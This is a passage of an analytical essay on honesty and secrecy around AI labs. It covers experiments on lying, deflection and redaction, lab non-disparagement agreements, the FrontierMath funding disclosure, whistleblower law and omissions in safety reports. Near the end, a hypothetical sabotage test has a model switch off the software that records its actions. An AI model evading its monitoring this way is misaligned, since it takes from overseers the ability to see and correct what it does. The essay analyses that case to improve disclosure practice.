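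These results are weak evidence on whether a lab employee should lie. The lies in the experiments were meant to help the person who heard them, whereas "No, it passed everything" helps the lab and could harm a guest who runs a hospital's computers. If listeners judge a lie by what it does to them, we should expect him to resent this one. The results are more useful as evidence that the researcher is a poor judge of how her silence feels to him. One team ran all seven experiments, though it found the disagreement in several settings.

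### How to decline a question

People also misjudge how a refusal to answer will look. In 2016 Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton published seven experiments on people who withhold personal information. In one, which Discover describes, participants imagined applying for a job and being asked about drug use. About 70% thought that not answering would make a better impression than admitting drug use. But participants who played the employer said they would rather hire the applicant who admitted it.

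*Study suggests hiding personal information judged the worst by others* (2016) adds that this applies only when the other person suspects or discovers the concealment. A refusal always meets that condition because the listener hears it.

*Something to Talk About* (2016), a separate hiring experiment with more than 3,000 people, found a similar result. Participants overwhelmingly preferred female applicants who gave any personal or family information over otherwise identical applicants who gave none.

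This gives the researcher at the dinner a reason to add a few words to her refusal, such as "My contract covers everything we haven't released." It should also help if the guest knows that she never discusses unreleased models, because then it's clear that she isn't singling out one question the way the job applicant did.

People can also answer a direct question with a question of their own. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017), in *The Economic and Interpersonal Consequences of Deflecting Direct Questions*, call this deflection and compare it with honest answers, lies and refusals in response to awkward questions such as "Do you have other offers?" In four experiments, people who deflected lost less money than those who answered honestly, damaged their reputation less than those who lied, and lost less goodwill than those who refused to answer. The journal version (2019) covers eight experiments.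 Deflection works because the other person feels obliged to answer a direct question, even though the deflector has just avoided one.

Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) recommends preparing deflections, such as jokes, in advance. Someone asked about her salary might say, "Will that impact who pays for coffee?"

So if the guest asks whether the model failed and the researcher replies, "Why, what have you heard?", he will probably like her better than if she had refused to answer. But he may start talking about what he has heard and not notice that she never answered. A plain refusal would have told him that she was holding something back, and knowing that might matter more to him than a pleasant evening. Deflection probably also works less well with repetition, since a government official who meets her every month would soon recognise it.

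### Whether people are suspicious enough of silence

Listeners don't always think the worst of silence. The theory of unravelling predicts that they will, and so almost everyone with checkable information will disclose it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game. One player could either truthfully reveal private information or stay silent, and the other had to work out what it was.

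Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they repeatedly got feedback on their guesses. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and those who expected receivers to be less suspicious of silence withheld more. An earlier version of the paper (2015) found that receivers did better when the experimenters told them how often senders disclosed at each level of quality.

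An invented example shows how much such figures could matter. Suppose AI labs run 100 safety tests, and the models pass 80 and fail 20. The labs publish 76 of the passes but only four of the failures, so 16 of the 20 unpublished results are failures. A reader who assumed that unpublished tests failed about as often as tests in general would put the chance of failure at 20% for each, when it is 80%. He could correct his estimate if he knew the publication rates for passes and failures. The labs would have to supply those rates, or let an evaluator such as METR count the unpublished results.

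Without them, readers of safety reports are probably in a worse position than the players. The players could learn from feedback, but a reader seldom finds out what an omitted test showed. The players could also easily tell that the sender had something to reveal, whereas a reader may not know that a test took place.

Jin and colleagues found that people weren't suspicious enough of silence, while the hiring experiments found that people strongly disliked it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an employer can think less of an applicant who won't answer and still underestimate what the applicant is hiding. The right amount of suspicion also depends on who stays silent. In the game, silence mostly hid bad news, so receivers should have been very suspicious. But many people with nothing to hide would refuse to tell an employer about their private lives, so an employer who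 assumed the worst could easily be unfair.

### When a misleading truth comes out

Many people use true statements to mislead. In *Artful Paltering* (2014), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied this in experiments that, according to Time, involved more than 1,750 people. Over half of the business executives they surveyed at Harvard admitted misleading people this way.

The psychology writer Alex Fradera describes a negotiation experiment in which a buyer hid his commercial plans and large budget, either by lying or by saying something true but misleading. Misleading the other side gave an advantage at first. Once participants learned the truth, they judged the two kinds of deception equally bad and didn't want to do business with either kind of deceiver again.

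*Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine* reports a survey in which 41.5% of respondents thought giving patients false information was worse than misleading them with true information, 16% thought the reverse, and 42.5% saw no moral difference. But when the survey described particular medical cases, many respondents accepted partial disclosure in some of them, while very few supported an outright lie.

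People who deceive others also seem to regard misleading as less wrong than lying. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, people who stood to gain by deceiving someone preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially when they could tell part of it. So the researcher who mentions only that the model easily passed the bioweapons test may feel much better about that answer than the guest will after reading about the failed test in the newspaper.

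I would treat the paltering paper with some caution because Francesca Gino, one of its authors, has since faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Harvard's website cites the published version (2017) without mentioning a retraction, but that doesn't establish that anyone has audited the data. The accusations don't show that this paper is wrong, but I wouldn't base a policy on it until a team without any of the original authors had repeated the negotiation experiment.

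If the result holds, it should apply fairly well to labs, since a lab and a regulator also have conflicting interests and only one of them knows the facts. The regulator might react more strongly, because readers of a safety report may not expect manoeuvring as negotiators do.

### Whether trust recovers

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tried to separate the damage done by a lie from the damage done by bad behaviour. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, received $6 in each of seven rounds and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return.

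The partner was fictitious. Everyone saw the partner return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Half the participants also got a false message before each of the first two rounds, beginning with "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, some received a promise to return $9 from then on, some an apology, some both and some neither.

Among people who received no promise or apology, those who hadn't been lied to soon began passing again. Those who had been lied to were less likely to pass, and the gap grew over the honest rounds. The lie reduced the chance of passing by an estimated 15 percentage points in the fourth round, 30 in the fifth and 36 in the sixth.

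A lie also made later promises less effective. The promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by about 58 percentage points when the partner hadn't lied before, but by only about seven when he had. An apology alone made no significant difference. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) used a similar game and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it. Schweitzer and colleagues had tested for this interaction, but it wasn't significant.

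The experiment also shows that a lie can pay at first but lose money over time. If the partner had been real, a liar would have earned an average of $12.10 in each of the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for someone who took the money without lying. In each of the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95, compared with $6.48. The liar's lead would be about $7.14 after two rounds, but it would shrink by $2.53 a round and be gone after three more. The later losses would probably matter more to a lab that wants a regulator to believe it for the next ten years, because the two will deal with each other many times.

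The paper's conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers is stronger than seven rounds of data can support. The long-run gap of 37 points is a projection from the researchers' model. The lie also persuaded more people to pass their money in the second round, so more of them lost it, and some of their lasting distrust may come from that loss.

Trust could be harder to repair in real relationships than in this experiment. Participants saw what their partner would have returned even when they kept their money, so they kept getting evidence that he had reformed. A regulator who stops relying on a lab's reports may also stop reading them, and so miss any such evidence. The players were also strangers, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship.

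### Black boxes on a page

A redaction is a form of refusal, since the reader can see that somebody has removed something. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested how redactions affect people's beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed the fuel tank. A conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government covered it up.

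All participants first read a balanced summary of both accounts. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space to look like redactions. The third group read old recipes. The first experiment had 2,524 participants and gave no reason for the redactions. The second had 2,515 new participants and included the explanation that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. The table shows how many people leaned towards the conspiracy theory afterwards.

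| What people read | First experiment | Second experiment, with a reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 26% | 29% |
| Documents without black boxes | 18% | 20% |
| The same documents with black boxes | 24% | 24% |

The documents reduced suspicion, but the black boxes cancelled about 70% of that effect in the first experiment and about half in the second, measured on the researchers' six-point scale of belief. The second experiment gave a reason for the boxes, which may have helped a little, but the two experiments had different participants, a year apart, so the difference could be chance. People who already tended to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly to the boxes than others did.

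Of these studies, this one tests the situation most like a lab's safety report. It suggests that a report with visible cuts will reassure readers less than a complete one, even if the cuts hide nothing important. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). It could be larger in practice, because real redactions also remove information that might have persuaded readers.

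People shown a redacted document were no more suspicious than people given recipes. But the people with the recipes didn't know there were any documents to read, unlike a regulator who knows that a report exists and can't get it. The result therefore doesn't show that a lab loses nothing by publishing no report at all.

Nyhan and colleagues replicated their main result, which most of the other studies didn't do. But both experiments used online workers who were younger than the general public, and both concerned a single plane crash. They also didn't test a specific description of what was missing, such as METR's list of what it cut from the GPT-5 evaluation.

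### Where the experiments disagree

Admitting a fault doesn't seem to help when the fault is a willingness to lie, even though the hiring experiments suggest that people should admit their faults. In five experiments by Huppert and colleagues, speakers who admitted that they thought lying was sometimes okay, like the invented politician, got moral ratings 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations lower than hypocrites who told the same lies. These differences are several times the effect of the black boxes. The frank speakers also did worse than people who took no position on lying.

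A possible reason is that admitting that you sometimes lie raises doubts about everything you say next, whereas admitting past drug use settles a question. This is awkward for meta-honesty, because the same public that approves of a lie to spare a cook's feelings seems to dislike hearing that someone would tell one. Huppert and colleagues describe games in which players even thought better of people who avoided finding out whether their honesty would hurt anybody, because they expected those who did find out to tell harmful lies as well as kind ones. This suggests that a safety worker, when explaining her policy on lying, should start with the lies she would never tell.

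The studies suggest that when a secret is likely to come out, refusing to answer is better than lying or misleading. Listeners dislike a refusal immediately, but giving a reason seems to reduce the dislike, and there is no false statement for them to discover later. A lie works until it is discovered, and then makes the liar's later promises less convincing. A misleading truth appears to do about as badly as a lie once discovered, though the evidence for this is mainly from the paltering paper. Maurice Schweitzer worked on that paper and on the experiments on deflection and trust repair, so the three sources are less independent than they look.

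If a secret never comes out, the same results make lying look attractive, because refusing to answer is sure to hurt the speaker, while lying does her no harm that she can see. These experiments therefore give a lab employee little reason to be honest if she expects nobody to check, and her listeners have good reason to want someone who can.

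## What happens when a lab's agreement with its staff is itself secret?

Former employees are often the best people to check a lab's claims, because they saw how it tested its models and it can no longer fire them. If dozens of employees leave and hardly any complain, outsiders may conclude that the lab takes safety seriously. In 2024 it turned out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both got departing staff to promise not to criticise them, and that people who had signed weren't free to disclose that they had made this promise.

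### How two common clauses combine

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising the other party, even if the criticism is an honest opinion about well-known facts. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them from revealing particular information, which can include the agreement's own terms. Many companies use both when an employee leaves. If the terms are secret, the former employee can't criticise the company and can't tell anyone why.

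Suppose the researcher from the dinner leaves her lab and, in return for three months' pay, signs an agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement exists. A year later the same guest asks her whether the lab was careful. If the agreement weren't secret, she could reply, "I've agreed not to criticise them," and he would know to read nothing into her silence. She could instead say that she never discusses former employers, but then she would have to stop praising the university where she used to work. Or she could mention only what the lab did well, which would mislead him.

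Secret agreements can have a large effect on public opinion. Suppose 100 people have left a lab, 40 of them think it is reckless, and half of those 40 would say so publicly if they were free to. The public would then hear from 20 critics. Now suppose 90 of the 100 have signed secret agreements not to criticize the lab, and keep to them. If the other ten have the same range of opinions, four of them think the lab is reckless and two say so. An observer who knows that about half of critics usually speak up, but doesn't know about the agreements, will estimate that only four of the 100 think the lab is reckless.

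His estimate would be much closer to the truth if he knew which ten people were free to talk, since two public critics out of ten suggests that about 40% are worried. Knowing only that some people had signed would at least stop him from counting silence as approval.

Companies have reasons for each clause. After a messy dismissal, an employee may give a one-sided account that the company can't answer without revealing things about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. Confidentiality stops the next person who leaves from demanding the same payment. But neither reason requires the company to hide that it bought someone's silence. A narrower contract could keep the sum secret and still let the person say, "They paid me not to complain about being fired."

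### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements of this kind. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which appeared on the LessWrong forum later that month, dates the practice to 2017 or earlier and quotes the main clauses. Signers promised for life not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also had to "now and forever keep the terms" confidential, so they couldn't mention the ban on criticism, which was one of those terms. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable without limit for damages OpenAI might suffer.

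OpenAI also threatened people who joined after it created a profit-making arm in 2019, saying that if they refused to sign, it could cancel their vested equity or stop them from selling it. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at OpenAI it was often worth millions of dollars. In an ordinary severance deal, someone who refuses to sign only misses out on a bonus.

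Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he never signed, he was free to talk about it, and his public remarks about what he was giving up helped make the agreement public.

The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over former employees' equity. The signature made his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove he lied, since a chief executive can sign papers without reading them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it was dropping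 the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

The release was confusing. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* and the comments beneath it, OpenAI sent at least two versions of the email. One said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The other released people from the bans on criticising OpenAI and recruiting its staff, but didn't mention the duty to keep the agreement confidential. A former employee who worked there in 2017 received the second version and wanted to announce it, but noticed that saying "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement" would reveal that the agreement had existed. This person stayed silent, asked OpenAI for permission, and got it. Other former employees may have stayed silent without asking.

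Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, didn't know what legal force an email had, because her original agreement allowed changes only in a document that both parties had signed.

It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. Barnes says that when she signed, she assumed the clause couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She also says fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thinks that if the agreement influenced her, it was because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps to what she signs, so that they would trust her with confidential information. She says three other things restrain critics more: confidentiality agreements covering whatever they saw at work, the informal ways a lab can make life difficult for them or their friends, and the wish to be a neutral expert instead of a campaigner.

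Her account suggests that removing the non-disparagement clauses wouldn't have led to many complaints. But she is only one person, and people who took the clause more literally than she did had more reason to keep quiet. They also couldn't easily compare interpretations, because discussing the clause with former colleagues could have broken the agreement.

Lawyers and former staff also disagreed about its reach. The post first described a provision against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors and suppliers as a ban on almost anything that might harm its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the provision was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. The post was then updated with his objection and a note that he might be right.

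### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow for AI because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared weren't illegal.

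The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned. They should set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as the staff protect trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

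The last principle requires the most from a company. It would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed, and she could be wrong about that in the same self-flattering way as Yudkowsky's would-be liar. The first principle requires much less, because it protects the sharing of opinions and public facts, which a lab can allow without exposing trade secrets.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had previously worked at Anthropic, signed a letter against non-disparagement agreements while he was under one himself. That agreement didn't allow him to tell readers about it.

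### Anthropic and the word "unclear"

Anthropic's agreements became public a few weeks later. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, "on the basis of private information I can't share", that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements covered by non-disclosure agreements. He said he knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

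One reader asked how many times Habryka thought Anthropic had done this. He declined to answer because doing so would "leak too many bits" about confidential matters. He also said he was using "employee" to cover both current and former staff, to make his sources harder to identify. Another reader worried that someone had broken a contract to tell him, and asked him to confirm or deny it. Habryka refused for "confidentiality/glommarization reasons".

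These refusals are a fair example of how glomarization should work, and Habryka announced in advance that he would be slow to answer detailed questions. But his readers had to decide whether to believe a serious accusation without seeing any evidence. They could judge him only by his record and by what Anthropic said next.

Some people tested Habryka's claim by asking Anthropic's staff to deny it. One current employee reread his contract and found no such terms. Another reader pointed out that this showed little, because OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their agreement until they were leaving. A former employee's denial was stronger evidence. He had left in June 2023 and said that Anthropic never offered him such an agreement. This showed that the practice wasn't universal, but Habryka hadn't claimed that it was.

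In early July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company. He wrote that it had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He added that Anthropic regretted "that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

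Habryka objected to the word "unclear". The agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers from mentioning the non-disparagement clause, and he wrote that McCandlish's statement looked to him like "a straightforward lie".

Nanda then confirmed that he had signed one of these agreements. He had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022, and received a cash payment for signing. Anthropic had now released him, and he published the two clauses. In the first, he and the company each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party". In the second, both promised to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, with some exceptions.

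In its next statement, Anthropic said it was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". The company explained that it meant anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whatever their agreement said. Habryka complained that this still didn't answer his question. He wanted a plain admission that Anthropic had asked people to sign agreements they couldn't mention.

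McCandlish's sentence would be literally true if, for example, three of Anthropic's agreements were ambiguous and ten were explicit. But a reader would assume he had described the worst of them, just as the dinner guest assumed the researcher would mention a failed test. That reading implies that no agreement clearly required secrecy, but Nanda's did. One reader offered to bet that most people would understand the sentence this way, while another thought "unclear" was an acceptable word for a spokesman to use.

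Whether the sentence was a lie depends on what McCandlish believed. Nanda said it wouldn't greatly surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known about the explicit clause, which would make the sentence an honest mistake. If he did know, he was misleading people, though perhaps not lying. Outsiders can't tell whether he knew. The follow-up statement, written after Habryka and Nanda had both objected, used a double negative instead of "yes, we did".

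Anthropic could have avoided the dispute. It had begun changing its agreements on 1 June, two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, so somebody there had seen the similarity. A few readers asked why it hadn't announced the change then and taken credit for it. Because it waited until Habryka forced the issue, the reform looked like an excuse.

Anthropic compares fairly well with OpenAI in other respects. Nanda had no equity to lose, and the company paid for an independent lawyer who negotiated some changes for him. He didn't ask to remove the secrecy, and later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Once released from the agreement, he was broadly a fan of Anthropic, and his main criticism was that it might be speeding up the race to build more capable models. Before his release, outsiders could not have known whether he was keeping quiet about a scandal or a mild disagreement over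 strategy.

### How a canary works

The usual answer to a secret restriction is a canary. In the United States, the government can order a telecommunications or internet company to hand over a customer's data and forbid the company to tell anyone. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such an order, and delete it if one arrives.

This relies on American courts giving the government much more power to forbid a statement than to compel a false one, which makes it hard to force a company to leave the sentence up. But Australia has made it illegal in some cases to reveal either that a warrant exists or that none does, which rules out the canary as well as the disclosure.

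*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adapted the idea to former employees. It listed more than 500 people who might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and invited anyone not bound by it to say so. Only five of them had publicly reported being released. The method didn't require anyone to have posted a statement beforehand. If Bob and Joe say they are not bound, Alice's silence becomes more noticeable.

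How much more depends on how many of the people who are free to speak do so. Suppose 250 of 500 former employees are still under the agreement and can't say anything, while the other 250 are free to speak. The table shows four possibilities for how many of those 250 speak, using the same reasoning as the formula for refusals.

| Share of free people who say so | Free people who stay silent | Chance that a silent person is still under the agreement |
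|---|---|---|
| 2% | 245 | 51% |
| 10% | 225 | 53% |
| 50% | 125 | 67% |
| 90% | 25 | 91% |

The list began roughly at the first row, since five people are 2% of 250. At that level, readers could infer almost nothing from someone's silence, and it would have been unfair to suspect any particular person. Silence would have become strong evidence only if nearly everyone who was free had spoken up.

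The list named several people whose jobs made the question important, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. A government that relies on someone to judge OpenAI's models would want to know whether that person has promised never to criticise OpenAI. One commenter replied that officials in such jobs rarely criticise companies in public and probably didn't feel constrained in their official work. Another answered that the rare occasions when they need to speak are the ones that matter.

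Making the list public also put pressure on people who had never signed. Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Chris Painter of METR were listed until they reported that they hadn't signed. They could easily correct the record, but someone who had signed and not been released couldn't confirm the suspicion without breaking the agreement or deny it without lying.

A lab could also use a contract to defeat canaries. One commenter noted that the rule against compelled speech restrains governments, and that a private agreement may be able to compel a statement. A future exit agreement might require signers to leave an old canary in place. A court could well refuse to enforce a term that made someone lie, and it is hard to imagine a lab suing over one, but a cautious employee might not want to take the risk.

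Canaries from current staff need careful wording. "I am not under a non-disparagement agreement" doesn't cover what the speaker will be asked to sign on the last day of work. One Anthropic employee gave a better version in 2024, saying that he would refuse to sign a self-concealing agreement if asked. This prediction may turn out to be wrong, but it commits him publicly before anyone offers him money to sign.

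### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar dispute began in London in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned from Google DeepMind because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway and made the clause public.

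Her colleagues then checked their own contracts, prompted by the resignation of two researchers over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*, and *The Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an employee who told the *Post* that the public "deserves to know" about harms from AI, and that people can often learn of them only from staff.

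This clause was less secret than OpenAI's. Staff could reread it in their employment contracts at any time, and none of the reporting suggests that they had promised to hide it. But some of them evidently didn't know or had forgotten it was there, and the public didn't know at all. An unnoticed clause can distort what outsiders infer from silence as much as one that staff are forbidden to mention, but it is much easier to expose, because only one person has to be willing to show her contract.

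Google responded by removing the restriction on former employees from new contracts, and an executive told British staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who had already left. A spokesperson told the *Post*, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." But Google didn't change existing contracts. One employee said of this, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

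The employee has a point. A promise not to enforce a clause protects staff less than deleting it would, as Barnes noticed about OpenAI's email. A later executive might decide to enforce it, and a former engineer deciding whether to publish a critical essay has to consider the worst case. Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion, and Liguori told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

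The assurance also covers only people who have left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the new contracts drop the part that extended the ban beyond employment, which implies that current staff still have to keep their criticism inside the company. Google hasn't disclosed how many people are under the lifetime version.

According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, the company was looking at changing the old contracts too by 1 December. Steinhorn interviewed Liguori and two employees who support a union, so this isn't an announcement from Google, and Steinhorn doesn't say what the new wording would be. Around 1,200 London staff are due to vote on whether the union should negotiate for them. Liguori also told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with so restrictive a clause. That may be true of contracts now in use, but OpenAI's old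 exit agreement was also secret and lasted for life.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | Mostly on leaving, with severance pay | On joining |
| What they risked by refusing | Equity they had already earned | A payment they had not yet received | The job |
| Whether they could mention the clause | No | No, under at least some agreements | Apparently yes |
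| What the company did once it was public | Dropped the clause and released most signers | Dropped the clause and let signers talk about it | Changed new contracts and promised not to enforce old ones against leavers |

In all three cases the company backed down within weeks of publicity, which suggests that it didn't value the clause enough to defend it in public. But somebody has to find out first, and OpenAI's practice had lasted about seven years by the time Piper reported it.

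### A secret funder

Organisations can also sign secret agreements with each other. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, published a mathematics test called FrontierMath. Dozens of mathematicians had written hundreds of very hard, unpublished problems for it, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the test to thank OpenAI for its support.

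OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known this. After one contributor complained on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or the access until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

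Epoch seems never to have said that it had no corporate funder. But researchers normally name whoever pays for a test, especially when the test will be used on the funder's own product, so readers who saw no funder named assumed there wasn't one worth mentioning. That silence was deceptive by the standard Carson applies to withheld information. The mathematicians had an even stronger claim to be told than the readers did, because they didn't know they were deciding whether to work for OpenAI.

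Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, and a company can use a test's problems to track progress without training on them. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems, which would let it check whether a model did suspiciously better on the rest.

However, the concealment made innocent discrepancies look bad. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The difference from OpenAI's result could have been harmless, since OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, had probably given it more computing time, and may have tested it on a different selection of problems. Readers might have accepted this easily if they had known about the funding from the start, but after January many were inclined to suspect cheating.

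Epoch could have asked for a contract that kept the problems secret but let Epoch name the customer. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding its role, Epoch could still have told the mathematicians, "An AI company we can't name is paying for this and will see your problems." Some of them would have declined, but none would have felt tricked.

### What the law protects

Several laws make confidentiality and non-disparagement terms unenforceable against someone who reports serious wrongdoing to the right person. These laws differ on what counts as serious and who the right person is.

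Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has barred developers of the most capable AI models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting danger, and from punishing employees who report it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

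She can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, to her manager or to a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who ran the hacking test would probably qualify. A salesman who overheard her discussing it probably wouldn't, although California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a breach of the law to the government. Contractors don't qualify either, and because the Act refers to employees, it is less clear whether it protects people who have already left. The Act also doesn't cover disclosures to private groups or the press, a gap Bullock pointed out after the OpenAI firings.

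Federal securities law adds some protection. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. The rule helps if a lab has misled its investors about a danger, but it helps less if the lab has only been reckless.

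In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement that would prevent a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety, and that revealing it is in the public interest. Telling the employer or an official regulator is fairly straightforward, but going to the press is harder to justify. The worker normally has to believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic expressly exempted protected disclosures, so even the concealed version left him free to go to a regulator.

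This wouldn't necessarily help Liguori. The Act protects people who disclose information, but much of what she has said is a moral judgement about contracts that newspapers had already reported. Non-disparagement clauses restrict this kind of speech, and whistleblower laws tend not to protect it. A safety researcher who thinks her old lab is going too fast, but can't point to a broken law or a secret test, is in the same position.

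Two bills in the US Congress would go further than California in some ways. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. The act would protect employees and contractors across the country who tell a regulator, Congress or their own managers about a breach of federal law involving AI, a security flaw, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and could not waive that right in an employment contract. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

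Neither the bills nor SB 53 would meet the "Right to Warn" letter's fourth request, which was to protect staff who go public when every other route has failed. They also don't require a lab to disclose what its staff have signed. A lab could do that voluntarily by publishing its standard employment and exit agreements. Outsiders would then know how to interpret a former employee's silence, and applicants could read the exit agreements before accepting the job, when it is easiest to object.

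## How should an AI lab's safety report show that something was left out?

A lab that publishes its exit agreements helps outsiders interpret what its former employees don't say. Outsiders also have to interpret omissions in safety reports, which describe how a lab tested a model and what risks it found. Every report leaves something out, but readers can allow for that if they know where the omission is and roughly what is missing.

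### One result left out in three ways

Suppose a lab runs 12 tests to see whether a new model will sabotage the company's own work. The model behaves well in 11 of them. In the twelfth, it switches off the software that records its actions in three of 50 attempts. Other companies use the same software, so the lab doesn't want to publish this result until somebody has fixed the flaw. It could write any of these:

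- **Silent omission:** "In 11 sabotage tests, the model never interfered with its monitoring."
- **General disclaimer:** The same sentence, plus a line on page 2: "We have left some information out of this report for security and commercial reasons."
- **Notice at the gap:** "In 11 of our 12 sabotage tests, the model never interfered with its monitoring. We have removed the twelfth result, which was worse, because it would help people disable software that other companies use. We took it into account when we rated the risk as low. METR has read the full text."

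If the lab leaves something out of the report without saying so, a reader will conclude that the lab ran 11 tests and nothing went wrong. The report's sentence is true, but it misleads him, just as the dinner guest was misled by hearing only about the bioweapons test.

The general disclaimer at least stops him from assuming the report is complete. But he can't tell whether the lab left out a failed test or the name of a supplier. If the lab puts the same line in every report, he can't infer anything from it, just as the guest couldn't infer anything from a refusal the researcher always gave.

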